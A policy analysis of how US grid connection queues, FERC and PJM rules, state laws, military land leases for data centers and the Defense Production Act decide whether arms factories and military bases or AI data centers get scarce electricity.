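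The study also gives several different figures for the growth in demand. One passage puts wartime demand at 5 times the baseline, another has demand rising 3- to 14-fold across the steel, titanium, electronics and aluminum industries, and the conclusion gives a range of two- to sixfold. The fivefold figure is the easiest to check, because dividing the energy for each material by its growth factor and adding the results gives a baseline of about 3.5 petajoules, a fifth of 17.4. The 14-fold figure is harder to explain, since the largest increase the study reports for any one material is tenfold.

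The American Gas Foundation, which has ties to the gas industry, paid for the study. The funding probably matters more for the recommendations, which include faster permits for gas pipelines, than for the 17.4 petajoules, which make the national problem look small. CSIS also recommends that the government clarify how a law phasing out fossil fuels in federal buildings applies to factories that the military owns. The American Gas Association, the industry's main trade group, describes this more broadly in *Natural Gas*, which lists "ending bans on natural gas infrastructure in federal buildings" among the study's key recommendations.

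### Why the researchers still see a regional risk

PJM's region has 55% of the country's titanium capacity, 50% of its aluminum capacity and almost a third of its steel capacity, according to CSIS. A week of power shortages on this one grid could therefore slow several military supply chains at once. The planned data centers equal about 30% of PJM's summer 2025 peak demand of 161 GW. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, already rates the region as having an elevated risk of shortfalls and expects the risk to be high by 2029. PJM's interim chief executive said in early 2026 that meaningful new generation was unlikely before 2032.

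A factory could run short of power even if its own needs are modest. A titanium plant that wants 20 MW for a new furnace has to wait in the same queue as everyone else. A plant that already has power could lose it in a cold snap if new demand has used up the region's reserves.

During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, Samsung, NXP and Infineon had to shut down their Texas chip plants so that homes could have power. They scrapped hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of silicon wafers and lost weeks of production. Data centers did not cause that shortage, which came before the AI boom. But developers now plan 163 GW of them on ERCOT's grid, and Texas has almost a third of American chip-making capacity.

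Gas adds to the risk because many plants burn it in their furnaces and also get their electricity from gas-fired power stations. In December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott froze gas wells and cut pressure in pipelines, and PJM had to use emergency procedures. CSIS judges the reliability of the gas supply by how much prices swing in winter, and finds that 27% of American chip plants face both an unreliable grid and an unreliable gas supply. Most of those plants are in Texas.

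Some of the regional evidence is weaker than it looks. CSIS rates grids with an index of how often, how long and how severely each county has lost power, and 73% of titanium capacity is in counties that score above 75. However, most outages come from damage to local lines, which building fewer data centers would not prevent. The aluminum share is also doubtful, because CSIS does not name the smelters behind it and none of the four still operating appears to be on PJM's grid. The two closest, in Indiana and Kentucky, are in the territory of MISO, the regional grid operator for much of the Midwest. CSIS also cites the Hawesville smelter, where power costs tripled in 2022, as a plant that stopped for 9 to 12 months, but it never reopened.

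The weights in the table suggest that, for some materials, putting military orders ahead of civilian ones would be cheaper than building new power lines. Production at the war rate needs about 135,000 tonnes of steel a year, roughly 0.1% of what American mills can make, and about 46,000 tonnes of aluminum, about 7% of current American smelter output. Mills could fill many of those orders by making civilian customers wait, with little or no extra electricity. This works less well for titanium and advanced chips, which are made in specialized plants that other factories cannot easily replace.

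CSIS does not identify an American arms factory that has failed to get power because of a data center. The best-known complaint of that kind came from the ammunition maker Nammo in Norway. The risk to American arms factories is mostly a forecast, though power shortages have slowed arms production before, in World War I.

### What the law requires for bases

The Department of Defense has been the country's largest electricity consumer for decades and uses close to 1% of the national total, according to *Electricity demand is rising* (Dockery, Rickerson and Bazilian, 2026), an analysis for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The department owns almost none of the plants that supply its bases. In 2008 it named 34 bases where a blackout would severely hamper work, and in 2009 federal auditors found that 31 of them got most of their power from commercial grids. Bases also need more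 electricity than they used to. Marine Corps officials say that hangars for the F-35 fighter use 150% more than those for the older Hornets and Harriers.

Title 10 of the US Code, sections 2911 and 2920, requires the Secretary of Defense to bring all the energy load that supports critical missions to at least 99.9% availability by September 30, 2030. That allows about 8.8 hours without power a year. Some of the most sensitive missions, such as radars, missile fields and satellite control, have standards as high as 99.9999%, which allows about 32 seconds a year.

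The law applies to critical missions, so a base could lose power in its housing and offices for days and still comply. The law makes the secretary, not the utility, responsible for meeting the standard. A base can meet it with its own equipment, such as a microgrid, a small local network that can keep running when the main grid fails. Congress told the department to favor energy sources that run all the time over emergency generators.

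The requirement does not move a base up a connection queue or give it priority over a data center for power. Other laws also do little to help a base in an outage. Dockery and colleagues found no federal statute, regulation or state utility code that requires a utility to restore or maintain a base's power ahead of an ordinary customer's, and federal designations of defense-critical grid equipment have not changed that. After an outage, Dominion, which serves Naval Station Norfolk in Virginia, restores power to hospitals, fire and police stations and water treatment plants before ordinary customers, but its priority list does not mention defense sites. California is a partial exception because its utilities have exempted government agencies essential to national defense from rotating blackouts since 1980, but the exemption does not cover repairs after a storm.

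### How states see a base

State energy planning often leaves military bases out, according to people Nicolette Santos interviewed for *The Hidden Security Challenge* (2026), a study at Harvard's Belfer Center. She spoke with 26 people from defense, energy and government, using Michigan as her case. When planners do include bases, Santos found, they treat them like other "large customers" and give no extra weight to their military missions. She calls this a governance gap because no one has clear authority or responsibility for making sure that bases get the power they need.

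Part of the problem is how bases manage energy. Each base has an energy manager, but that person often has other jobs, and civilian managers usually cannot make decisions for the whole base. Commanders tend to assume that power will always be available and that backup generators will work, though staff do not check the generators often. Some missions have no working backup power. When electricity prices rise, a base has to cover the increase with money meant for something else.

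Military culture also discourages bases from admitting a shortage, since that could reveal a weakness to an enemy. Some interviewees said that operating-level staff had clear signs that resilience goals were not being met but did not tell their leaders. State officials therefore may not hear about a problem until it is serious. Santos recommends that state utility commissions identify the defense-critical part of each base's demand and agree in advance on the order in which to restore it. She also wants the Defense Department to give states forecasts of its bases' power needs.

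The study is better evidence of how officials think about bases than of how often bases run short of power. Michigan has few active bases, and officials in states with large ones, such as Texas or Virginia, may pay more attention to them. Interviewees were fairly confident in the high-voltage grid and worried more about local lines, which storms damage most often. Santos considers failures of the high-voltage grid, though rarer, the greater danger to defense sites.

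### Has a data center cost a base its power?

There appears to be no public record of an American utility refusing power to a military base because of a data center. Santos writes that bases compete directly with other large customers as demand outgrows supply, but neither she nor Dockery and colleagues name a base that lost out.

One reason for the lack of a public case may be that most bases got their grid connections long ago, and a new data center does not take those away. A conflict would be most likely where a base needs more power for a new mission. Another reason may be the secrecy Santos describes, since a commander who had to delay a project for lack of power would have reasons to keep quiet. The lack of a public case is therefore only modest evidence that the problem is rare.

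The documented outages had causes other than data centers. Winter Storm Uri cut power to 12 of the 15 military installations in Texas for several days. For a critical mission without backup, a three-day outage would use up more than eight years of the downtime that the 99.9% standard allows. The blackouts happened because supply fell short of demand, and data centers could make such shortages more common if their demand grows faster than generation.

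On Guam, an island with major Navy and Air Force bases, a typhoon in May 2023 cut off power to 98% of electricity customers. A week later the island's utility had restored power to only about a quarter of them, and Naval Base Guam expected restoration to take several weeks. Andersen Air Force Base used its own generators while it flew resupply and evacuation missions. The outage shows why bases need backup power, but it isn't evidence that data centers could leave them short, because the storm would have destroyed the same power lines with or without data centers on the island.

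A base that generates its own power can also help its neighbors. During a heat wave in August 2020, San Diego's utility asked Marine Corps Air Station Miramar to run part of the base on its microgrid. That freed enough electricity for about 2,000 homes. The utility now gives the base credits when it does this.

### Leasing military land to data centers

Dockery and colleagues estimate that it would take decades and tens of billions of dollars to put advanced generation on every base. Data center developers might pay for some of it. The armed forces are offering them sites under a law that lets the military lease land it isn't using but wants to keep. Troy Warshel, a former senior defense official who now advises on energy and defense, argues in *How the US can turn an energy emergency into an opportunity* (2026) that a power plant on the base would supply both the data center and the military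 and reduce the load on the public grid.

The Air Force went first, offering land at five bases in Tennessee, California, New Jersey, Arizona and Georgia in October 2025 for leases of up to 50 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. Projects must have at least 100 MW of computing capacity. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* states that the data centers will mainly serve commercial customers and that the Air Force does not promise to use them.

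If a developer proposes its own energy source, the Air Force requires a right of first refusal on that power during a grid outage. The base can take the electricity before anyone else but must negotiate separately for it. If the data center runs on the public grid instead, the base gets no backup power from it and shares its lines with a very large new customer. Bidders must, however, submit a plan to prevent harm to the utilities that serve the base and nearby communities.

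The Army chose its first two data center developers in March 2026. The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, next to El Paso, Texas, and CyrusOne, a data center company, would build on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The companies would pay for everything, including eventual demolition. The Army expected the first computers to be running at Fort Bliss in fiscal year 2027 and at Dugway in 2029.

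The Fort Bliss plan is larger than the local power system. The complex would need 3 GW by 2029, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported, which is about 30% more than the highest demand El Paso Electric has ever had from its 460,000 customers. Two other large data centers are under way nearby:

| El Paso region | Power (GW) |
|---|---|
| El Paso Electric's generating capacity | 2.9 |
| El Paso Electric's record peak demand (summer 2023) | just over 2.3 |
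| Fort Bliss data center, planned for 2029 | 3.0 |
| Meta's data center, total planned demand | 1.0 |
| Fuel cells planned for Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus in New Mexico | 2.45 |

If the Fort Bliss complex drew all its power from El Paso Electric, the utility would need about 2.4 GW more than all its existing plants can produce on a day when other demand matched its 2023 record. That figure includes no reserve capacity and excludes demand from Meta, for which the utility already plans a 366 MW plant with more than 800 small gas generators.

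In April the Army had not decided whether to connect the complex to the regional grid and had made no formal request to the utility. Officials said the most likely source was efficient gas turbines, which either El Paso Electric or an independent company could build. They promised that residents' electricity and water bills would not rise. The schedule looks difficult, because CSIS puts the wait for new gas turbines at six to seven years. Turbines ordered in 2026 would arrive in 2032 or later unless the developer already has a place in line. The first stage is much smaller, at about 100 MW of computing.

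Under the plan, Carlyle would use most of the complex's capacity for its own business, and the Army would get a more secure section. Army officials mentioned drone warfare, targeting and personnel records as uses. A data center's location on a base is therefore a poor guide to how much of its demand is military, which matters for any rule that puts defense users first. In May, Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, raised the project's demands on local infrastructure and its security implications with the Secretary of the Army (Escobar, 2026, *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*). The project was still going ahead in October, according to *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* (Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje, 2026).

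Then, in June, the Army also sought developers for commercial power plants at seven installations (Jamison, 2026, *Army Issues RFP for Commercial Power Generation Under Strategic Capital Initiative*). In September, it conditionally selected three companies to negotiate leases at six (Patel, 2026, *Army Selects Three Developers for Commercial Power Projects at Six Installations*).

In November the Army offered land at nine more installations, including Fort Hood in Texas and Fort Bragg in North Carolina. The leases would run for 25 years, and bids are due on January 18, 2027 (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). Bidders may propose a power plant with or without a data center, but the Army will reject any bid for a data center alone. Its first choice is a physically isolated data center that can handle top secret work, and its second is a large commercial AI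 site.

The November terms give a base much stronger protection than the Air Force's. The power plant must be able to restore electricity to the base within one hour of a grid failure and keep it running for at least 14 days, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). A one-hour outage is within the 8.8 hours a year that the 99.9% standard allows, but sites with missions that can lose power for only 32 seconds a year would still need batteries or generators that start at once. Fourteen days of power would have covered the Texas blackouts of 2021 but not the weeks that Naval Base Guam expected to wait.

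The Army will accept gas turbines, fuel cells, batteries, advanced nuclear reactors and solar power with a dependable backup. But a gas plant on a base could run short of fuel in the same winter storm that brings down the grid, because both depend on the same pipelines. Storing enough fuel on site would avoid that problem, and so would using small reactors. The Army is under orders to have a small reactor running at a domestic base by September 30, 2028, and Fort Bragg is among nine candidate sites.

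Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, one of the nine installations on the November list, may end up with a weapons factory next to a data center. Korean-owned Hanwha Defense USA plans to spend $1.3 billion on a munitions factory there, on land leased under the same kind of arrangement. If the data center brings its own power plant, as the Army requires, the factory may gain a second source of electricity. If the power plant is late and the data center draws from the grid in the meantime, the data center and the factory could compete for the same local capacity. The Army could prevent this by writing into the lease that the data center cannot open before its power plant does.

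None of these projects has yet supplied a base with power. Neither the Fort Bliss nor the Dugway lease was final in late November, according to the Michigan radio station WHMI. Local governments may have little say if the leases go through. Anchorage, Alaska, recently adopted rules requiring assurance from the local utility that the grid has enough capacity for a new data center. A sponsor of the rules said they would probably not apply at Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson because it is outside the city's jurisdiction, according to an article carried by ArcaMax.

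## How do United States queue and permit rules decide who is connected?

Local rules may not apply on a military base, but elsewhere a data center developer needs approvals from federal, state and local authorities. Each authority controls part of the project, but none is responsible for comparing the data center with a factory that wants the same power.

### Who controls what

Under the Federal Power Act, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, which are sales of electricity to utilities and other resellers. States regulate power plants, local distribution and retail sales to final users. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) lists three matters involving large users that stay with the states: the terms of retail sales to them, which companies may sell to them, and where those users may build. State law gives towns and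 counties the power to zone land and issue building permits.

Federal and state regulators have authority over different parts of the connection process. When a large user applies, engineers study which lines and transformers the grid will need, and transmission rates cover the cost of the wider upgrades. Because FERC regulates those rates, it claims exclusive authority over the study. It does not claim authority to approve the data center or to tell a state what to charge the data center for electricity. Most of Texas is outside this system because wholesale sales within ERCOT's region do not count as interstate commerce.

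Suppose a steel mill and a data center in Ohio each need 300 MW from a line that has room for only one of them. FERC can make the grid owner study both under the same published rules and charge them on the same basis. The state utility commission approves their electricity rates, and the local utility generally has to serve any customer in its territory that accepts the terms. The county decides whether each may build on its site. If both pass, the earlier application normally wins, and officials have no procedure for choosing the mill because they think it is more useful. Sofi finds a similar gap in the dispute over costs. Federal regulators oversee how wholesale markets treat uncertain demand, states oversee which retail customers pay for it, and no institution has authority over both.

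### The Energy Department's proposal

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright tried to put more of the process under federal control, using a power that lets his department propose rules for FERC to consider. According to the law firm White & Case, the department asserted federal jurisdiction over connecting large users and wanted FERC to write standard procedures and agreements for them. The department also proposed studying a large user together with a power plant planned for the same place, since the pair might need fewer new lines than either would alone.

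The proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments. Many commenters, including Google, argued that connecting large users efficiently, particularly data centers, would serve national security and economic development. Companies other than arms makers can therefore also make a security argument to the regulator.

FERC agreed that the matter was urgent. It issued orders to individual grid operators, which it can require to change their rules, instead of writing one national rule. The docket for the Energy Department's proposal remains open, so FERC could still act in areas without a regional grid operator, including much of the Southeast.

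### Data centers beside power plants

The first of these orders, on December 18, 2025, dealt with users that sit next to a power plant and take electricity directly from it. FERC found that the tariff of the grid operator PJM, its published set of FERC-accepted rates and rules, was too vague about these arrangements and that this had led to unequal treatment, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025).

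FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding* (2025) told PJM to offer three kinds of transmission service. Take a 500 MW data center beside a nuclear plant:

- With full network service, the grid stands ready to supply all 500 MW if the nuclear plant shuts down. While PJM builds the lines that this requires, the data center can use an interim service that PJM may interrupt.
- With firm contract demand, the data center pays for a fixed amount, say 100 MW, and may not draw more than that from the grid.
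- With non-firm contract demand, it may draw up to an agreed amount, but only when the grid has room.

PJM's obligation to build depends on which service the user buys. A data center that limits itself to 100 MW leaves up to 400 MW of grid capacity for another user, possibly a factory. FERC's order applies to any end user connected on the power plant's side of the grid connection, so a smelter could use the same services. FERC made no findings on whether PJM has enough power plants.

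### Six orders in June 2026

On June 18, 2026, FERC sent show-cause orders to all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, requiring them to defend their existing rules or explain how they would fix them. FERC preliminarily found that the operators' tariffs appeared unjust and unreasonable because they did not clearly set out how to handle large users. The orders fell short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026) in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. But Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act.

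FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at one site, with a peak of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts. The PJM order asks for rules that would:

- accept applications on a rolling basis and finish the studies within 60 to 90 days;
- charge a non-refundable fee and demand more proof of readiness at each stage;
- make applicants disclose similar requests for the same project;
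- give PJM hourly forecasts and live data from large users, and equipment to disconnect them in an emergency;
- create services for users that are willing to cut back at certain times;
- speed up studies of power plants that would supply a large user nearby.

Because construction causes most of the delay, a 90-day study might shorten a seven-year wait in Virginia by only several months. Requiring proof of readiness could matter more, because it can free reserved capacity.

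The most expensive proposal for applicants is the cost recovery agreement, which would require a large user to post financial security and pay for network upgrades, even if its project never opens or uses less power than expected. The minimum payment would depend on how many megawatts the user requested, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). A developer that reserved 1,000 MW but used only 300 MW would still owe the minimum payment for 1,000 MW.

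The rule would treat a factory the same way, which could be expensive. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth around Dominion's territory, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment, or $1.2 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 50 MW plant would owe $60 million, and a 1.26 GW smelter would owe about $1.5 billion on top of the roughly $4 billio it costs to build. Real costs vary widely with location, and a plant on a strong part of the grid might need hardly any upgrades. But the owner of an AI data center can spread such a bill over a much larger investment, which includes the computers inside.

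FERC also told PJM not to disrupt existing commercial arrangements and to allow time to finish agreements that are nearly ready to sign. This protects companies that have already spent money based on the old rules. It also lets data centers that applied early keep most of their advantage, however strict the new rules become.

### PJM's plan to cut new users first

None of these proposals settles what to do when the wires are adequate but there are too few power plants. PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from data centers. In November 2025, its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2025), filed a complaint blaming data center growth for the shortage and high prices in the capacity market. The monitor wanted large users to wait in a queue until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. FERC turned down the complaint,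 RTO Insider reports.

In January 2026, PJM's board chose a different approach, under which large new users could either bring their own new generation or accept that PJM would cut their supply before calling on emergency reserves. On the same day, governors from PJM's 13 states and a White House energy council called for an emergency auction to buy new generating capacity. They wanted the companies supplying power to new data centers to pay for it, unless those data centers had secured their own capacity or agreed to cut back their use. Unlike PJM's plan, their statement named data centers specifically.

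PJM's detailed proposal would have applied to large loads that entered service after June 1, 2027. According to POWER Magazine, it set the threshold at 50 MW at one electrical site and sometimes counted affiliated buildings within a mile, which would have made it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a campus into smaller parts. In a shortage, PJM would first have used available power plants and voluntary cuts in demand, then stopped certain exports and other interruptible transactions, and then curtailed the new large loads.

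Under the plan, whether a customer could lose power would have depended on when it connected and whether new generation was added to match its demand, with no exception for industry. A 60 MW steel furnace that opened in July 2027 without matching generation could have lost power while a data center that opened a year earlier kept running.

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that the agency found the curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. *Strike Two* (2026), from the gas industry publication Marcellus Drilling News, emphasizes state jurisdiction and reports that two small parts of the plan survived. The decision left PJM without a general rule for refusing a large user it lacks the generation to serve, or for cutting that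 user off before others. PJM can still interrupt users that have chosen interruptible service.

*FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that in late September FERC approved only part of PJM's plan for the emergency auction because of concerns about who would pay, and that PJM postponed the auction. By early November PJM's utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads. Analysts at the bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might now buy as little as 630 MW, down from its original target of 6,800 MW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Forecasts whose revision can cut the target by about nine tenths within months are a weak basis for deciding who should wait for power. The lower estimate does not show that the shortage is over, since PJM had set out to fill a gap in its reserves.

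### The November filings

FERC had offered each operator up to 90 extra days to prepare a full proposal, and PJM asked for them. By November 19, five of the six operators had submitted separate plans, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026).

PJM's plan, filed on November 16, goes furthest in reorganizing the queue. It would study large users, power plants and grid upgrades together in one year, instead of in separate processes that take about two. Isabel Miller's *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half* (2026), on the Illinois news site Capitol Fax, reports that PJM defends the change partly by arguing that large loads are its only major source of demand growth. PJM's own announcement, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026), adds that applicants would have to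 prove their readiness and commit money earlier.

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in a band of states from Oklahoma to North Dakota, is the most useful comparison. FERC accepted SPP's rules for large loads in January and June 2026 and cited them as an example for PJM.

| Subject | FERC's request to PJM, June 2026 | SPP's accepted rules | PJM's November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
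| Studies | 60 to 90 days | Up to three extra studies for a large user | One year, down from two, for users and power plants together |
| Money before construction | Non-refundable fee and rising commitments | $10,000 fee and up to $325,000 in study deposits | Financial requirements earlier in the process |
| Curtailment | Services for users willing to limit their draw | Interruptible service for up to seven years while the user waits for firm supply | New transmission services for large users |
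| Own generation | Quicker study of plants that serve a nearby large user | Separate fast process for plants within two substations of the user | Same review as the large user |

SPP's fee and deposits come to at most $335,000, less than 0.01% of the $4 billion construction contract at Hawesville. FERC expects deposits on this scale to discourage speculative requests. They may deter a developer without financing, but are unlikely to deter one backed by a technology company. The seven-year limit on interruptible service is a stronger condition, because a user that has not secured firm power by then loses the service.

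The other operators' filings focus on flexible demand, rules for bringing new capacity and cost disclosure, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. SPP had argued in July that its existing framework already addressed many of FERC's concerns, the legal blog Climate Solutions Law (2026) reports.

PJM's plan was still a proposal on December 1, when the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, a trade group for large corporate buyers of electricity, attacked it. Writing for the group, John Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that one combined queue would slow down both new power plants and new customers. The objection has some force, because if an unfinished power plant application can change the result for every user in the same study, a factory might wait on unrelated projects. PJM answers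 that separate studies duplicate work and miss chances for a new plant and a new user to share equipment. Neither side can prove its case until PJM has run a full cycle.

### Could a grid operator put a steel mill first?

The Federal Power Act prohibits transmission rates and rules that are "unduly discriminatory or preferential." An operator may treat customers differently if it can show a good reason, and so far the reasons FERC has accepted have been about the grid. SPP, for instance, may require extra studies of large loads because sudden changes in their demand can disturb other customers' voltage. It generally doesn't let these loads change their demand by more than 20 MW per minute, so a 1,000 MW campus would take at least 50 minutes to reach full power.

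That limit applies to industrial users too. An electric arc furnace, which melts scrap steel, can change its demand by tens of megawatts within seconds, so it might have more trouble than a data center meeting the limit. SPP's definition covers any new commercial or industrial load of at least 50 MW, or of at least 10 MW if it connects at 69 kilovolts or below. The Oklahoma smelter would be well above the threshold, while a 20 MW titanium furnace would count only if it connected at the lower voltage.

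Under FERC's suggested definition, the titanium furnace would not count as a large load, so it would avoid the new fees and the cost recovery agreement. This helps smaller arms suppliers, but the exemption would not give the furnace any capacity.

MISO has proposed a rule to separate data centers from factories. It would define a "computational load" as a large load, above 50 MW, that includes at least 25 MW of information technology equipment. Howland (2026), in *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*, explains that this category would let MISO apply some reliability requirements only to data centers. A steel mill would not have to meet those requirements, but it would not move up the queue.

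A rule that put a titanium plant ahead of a data center because the military needs titanium would be much harder to justify. If the two have the same size, location and pattern of demand, they place the same burden on the grid. The plant's supporters could argue that the preference is not "undue" because national defense is a good reason for it. FERC has not adopted that reasoning in any of its recent orders on large loads, and a data center developer could reply that AI is also essential to defense. FERC would then have to decide which matters more, and its engineers and rate specialists have little basis for that judgment.

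The prohibition is meant to stop utilities from favoring their own affiliates, or customers with political friends, by calling them strategic. But under it, a grid operator cannot easily take account of what the country would lose if a particular factory had to wait five years. Changing that would probably take a decision by Congress or the president, or a state law on retail service.

### Texas's power to disconnect large users

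Texas has written its own rules because FERC does not regulate its main grid in the same way. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers users that demand at least 75 MW. Large users that connect after December 31, 2025, must install equipment that lets the grid operator or utility cut them off when ERCOT orders blackouts. Applicants must also pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and disclose whether they have a similar request elsewhere in the state.

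Backers of the Texas law wanted to keep homes supplied in another emergency like Winter Storm Uri and to stop speculative projects from inflating forecasts and grid costs. But for a 1,000 MW request, the minimum fee comes to $100 per megawatt. The queue kept growing after the law passed, which suggests that its passage deterred few applicants, though the state still needed time to write detailed rules. In March 2026, ERCOT made its own proposal for disclosing similar requests, which FERC cited as a model for PJM.

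Under the curtailment rule, a new chip plant that needs 75 MW could be disconnected just as a data center of that size could, despite the losses that chip plants suffered during Winter Storm Uri. The law does exempt critical industrial customers, for whom an outage would endanger people on the site. An explosives factory might qualify on those grounds, but not simply because it supplies the army.

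The Texas law and PJM's rejected plan were both meant to disconnect recent large users before other customers. Texas could pass its law because it controls both the wholesale market within ERCOT and retail service. PJM's plan failed partly because those powers belong to different governments there. A state inside PJM could pass a similar law for its own retail customers, but it could not bind the other 12 states.

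### Permits, moratoria and ballot measures

Permit rules do distinguish between uses, with some favoring data centers and others disfavoring them. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It covers data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI, and things they depend on, such as transmission lines, gas turbines and chips. It directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews for these projects and make federal land available. The administration's stated reason is that leadership in these technologies is essential to national security and economic prosperity.

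A chip factory can benefit from the order as a supplier to data centers, but an ammunition plant gets no help from it. The advantage may be small where a data center is on private land and needs few federal permits. The order does not change a project's place in a utility's connection queue.

In mid-2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul instead imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that technology companies use. According to Sofi, the order's stated purpose was to keep New Yorkers from paying for lines and other equipment built for large loads that might never fully materialize. Saving power for industry was not a stated reason, but the pause could have that effect because a factory that applies during the year faces fewer new competitors for the remaining capacity. However, data centers that already hold a connection agreement may have claimed much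 of that capacity.

FERC's orders are meant to solve the same cost problem by making each large user pay for what it reserves, without stopping anyone from applying. If that works, it will weaken the main reason for New York's moratorium. But state officials may not want to rely on it, because the new federal rules are not yet in force and would leave retail rates to the state.

Local voters have gone further than most governors. On November 3, 2026, they sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

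Local control does not reliably favor factories, though. The Oklahoma town of Inola used the same kind of authority to halt permits for an aluminum smelter that the federal government supports. Towns judge how a project would affect their own residents, and a smelter's fluoride emissions can worry them as much as a data center's demand for electricity. A town that rejects a data center also cannot choose who uses the electricity instead. The capacity goes back to the utility, and the next applicant in line may be a data center in another county.

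## Can the United States government put defense users first?

A grid operator would find it hard to justify moving an arms factory ahead of a data center, but the federal government put war industries first in both world wars. Several laws would let a president do something similar today. The Trump administration has used some of them for energy projects, mainly to add supply. There is no public sign that it has used any to put a factory or base ahead of a data center.

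### How Washington handled wartime shortages

American electricity demand grew by about 156% between 1912 and 1918. When Congress declared war in April 1917, power companies in the main factory towns were running out of reserves, according to War Department records cited in *Powering the Fight* (Emanuel, Rogers and Rickerson, 2026). Chemical and steel plants around Niagara Falls and Buffalo were short about 15 MW, roughly what one ordinary data center draws today. The shortage threatened supplies of chlorine for gas weapons, phosphorus for smoke bombs and alloys for shells and rifles.

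The War Department concluded that the country should have had more than enough power plants, but it lacked lines to carry the electricity to the factories. The government ordered conservation, gave essential industries priority for power and pressed utilities to connect their separate networks. In August 1918 the War Industries Board, which coordinated arms production, asked Congress to let the president take central control of the power system and build new plants. The war ended before Congress passed the bill.

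In March 1938, President Franklin Roosevelt had the War Department and the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, survey the country's generating capacity for war. The commission estimated that peacetime growth required another 1.14 GW and that a war would add 5 GW to that need. But in June 1940 Charles Kellogg, who led the electric industry's trade association, promised that electricity would not limit arms production. Less than three weeks after Pearl Harbor, he reported a shortfall of 600 MW.

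By then the government had authorized a federal lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, to make loans to utilities for the plants they needed. According to CSIS, the government also controlled where companies built new power plants so that supply would match wartime demand.

Aluminum production in Arkansas needed 120 MW, but the state had only 100 MW of generating capacity. In December 1941, eleven utilities in the region agreed to share power. They expected to get another 200 MW from existing power plants by building lines between their systems. Their agreement created the Southwest Power Pool, now the regional grid operator SPP. In May 1942, the War Production Board made such pooling compulsory with Limitation Order L-94, which required every utility to exchange power with others for war production and essential civilian uses. Factories and smelters still had occasional disruptions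 and coped by staggering their shifts.

The Korean War is a closer precedent for today. Electricity use had grown by 53% between 1944 and 1950, mostly because families bought appliances and farms got electric power. Arms production therefore had to expand on grids that civilian demand had already filled. Within months, a lack of power stopped aluminum production in the Pacific Northwest for nearly three weeks. Aluminum plants in North Carolina and alloy makers in South Carolina also had to cut back. Utilities had planned new power plants, but shortages of copper, steel and transformers delayed them.

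### Priority orders

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, three months into the Korean War. Under the Act, a new Defense Electric Power Administration decided which energy projects served defense, directed scarce materials to them and supported their loan applications.

Title I of the Act still contains the strongest powers. Its main section, *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, lets the president require a company to accept an order that promotes the national defense and to fill it before any other. The president may also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding directly who gets them. The president may use these powers to control the general civilian market in a material only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilians.

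The Department of Energy's current instructions, *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), require a supplier to honor a priority-rated contract even if that makes it late on other customers' orders. The higher of the two grades, DX, is only for programs of the highest national priority. Because its definition of energy includes electricity, the department could in principle rate an ammunition plant's power contract. The utility would then have to serve that contract before its unrated ones.

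Rating equipment orders would probably help more than rating electricity contracts. Suppose a titanium plant cannot expand until its utility installs a new transformer, and the transformer manufacturer has a two-year backlog. A rated order would move the transformer up the manufacturer's list. Rating the plant's electricity contract would not help until the transformer arrived.

It is less clear whether a rating could move a factory up a connection queue. The law covers services as well as materials, and a connection study is a service. But a grid operator that obeyed the rating would give one customer a preference that the Federal Power Act normally forbids, and the displaced data center would have good reason to sue.

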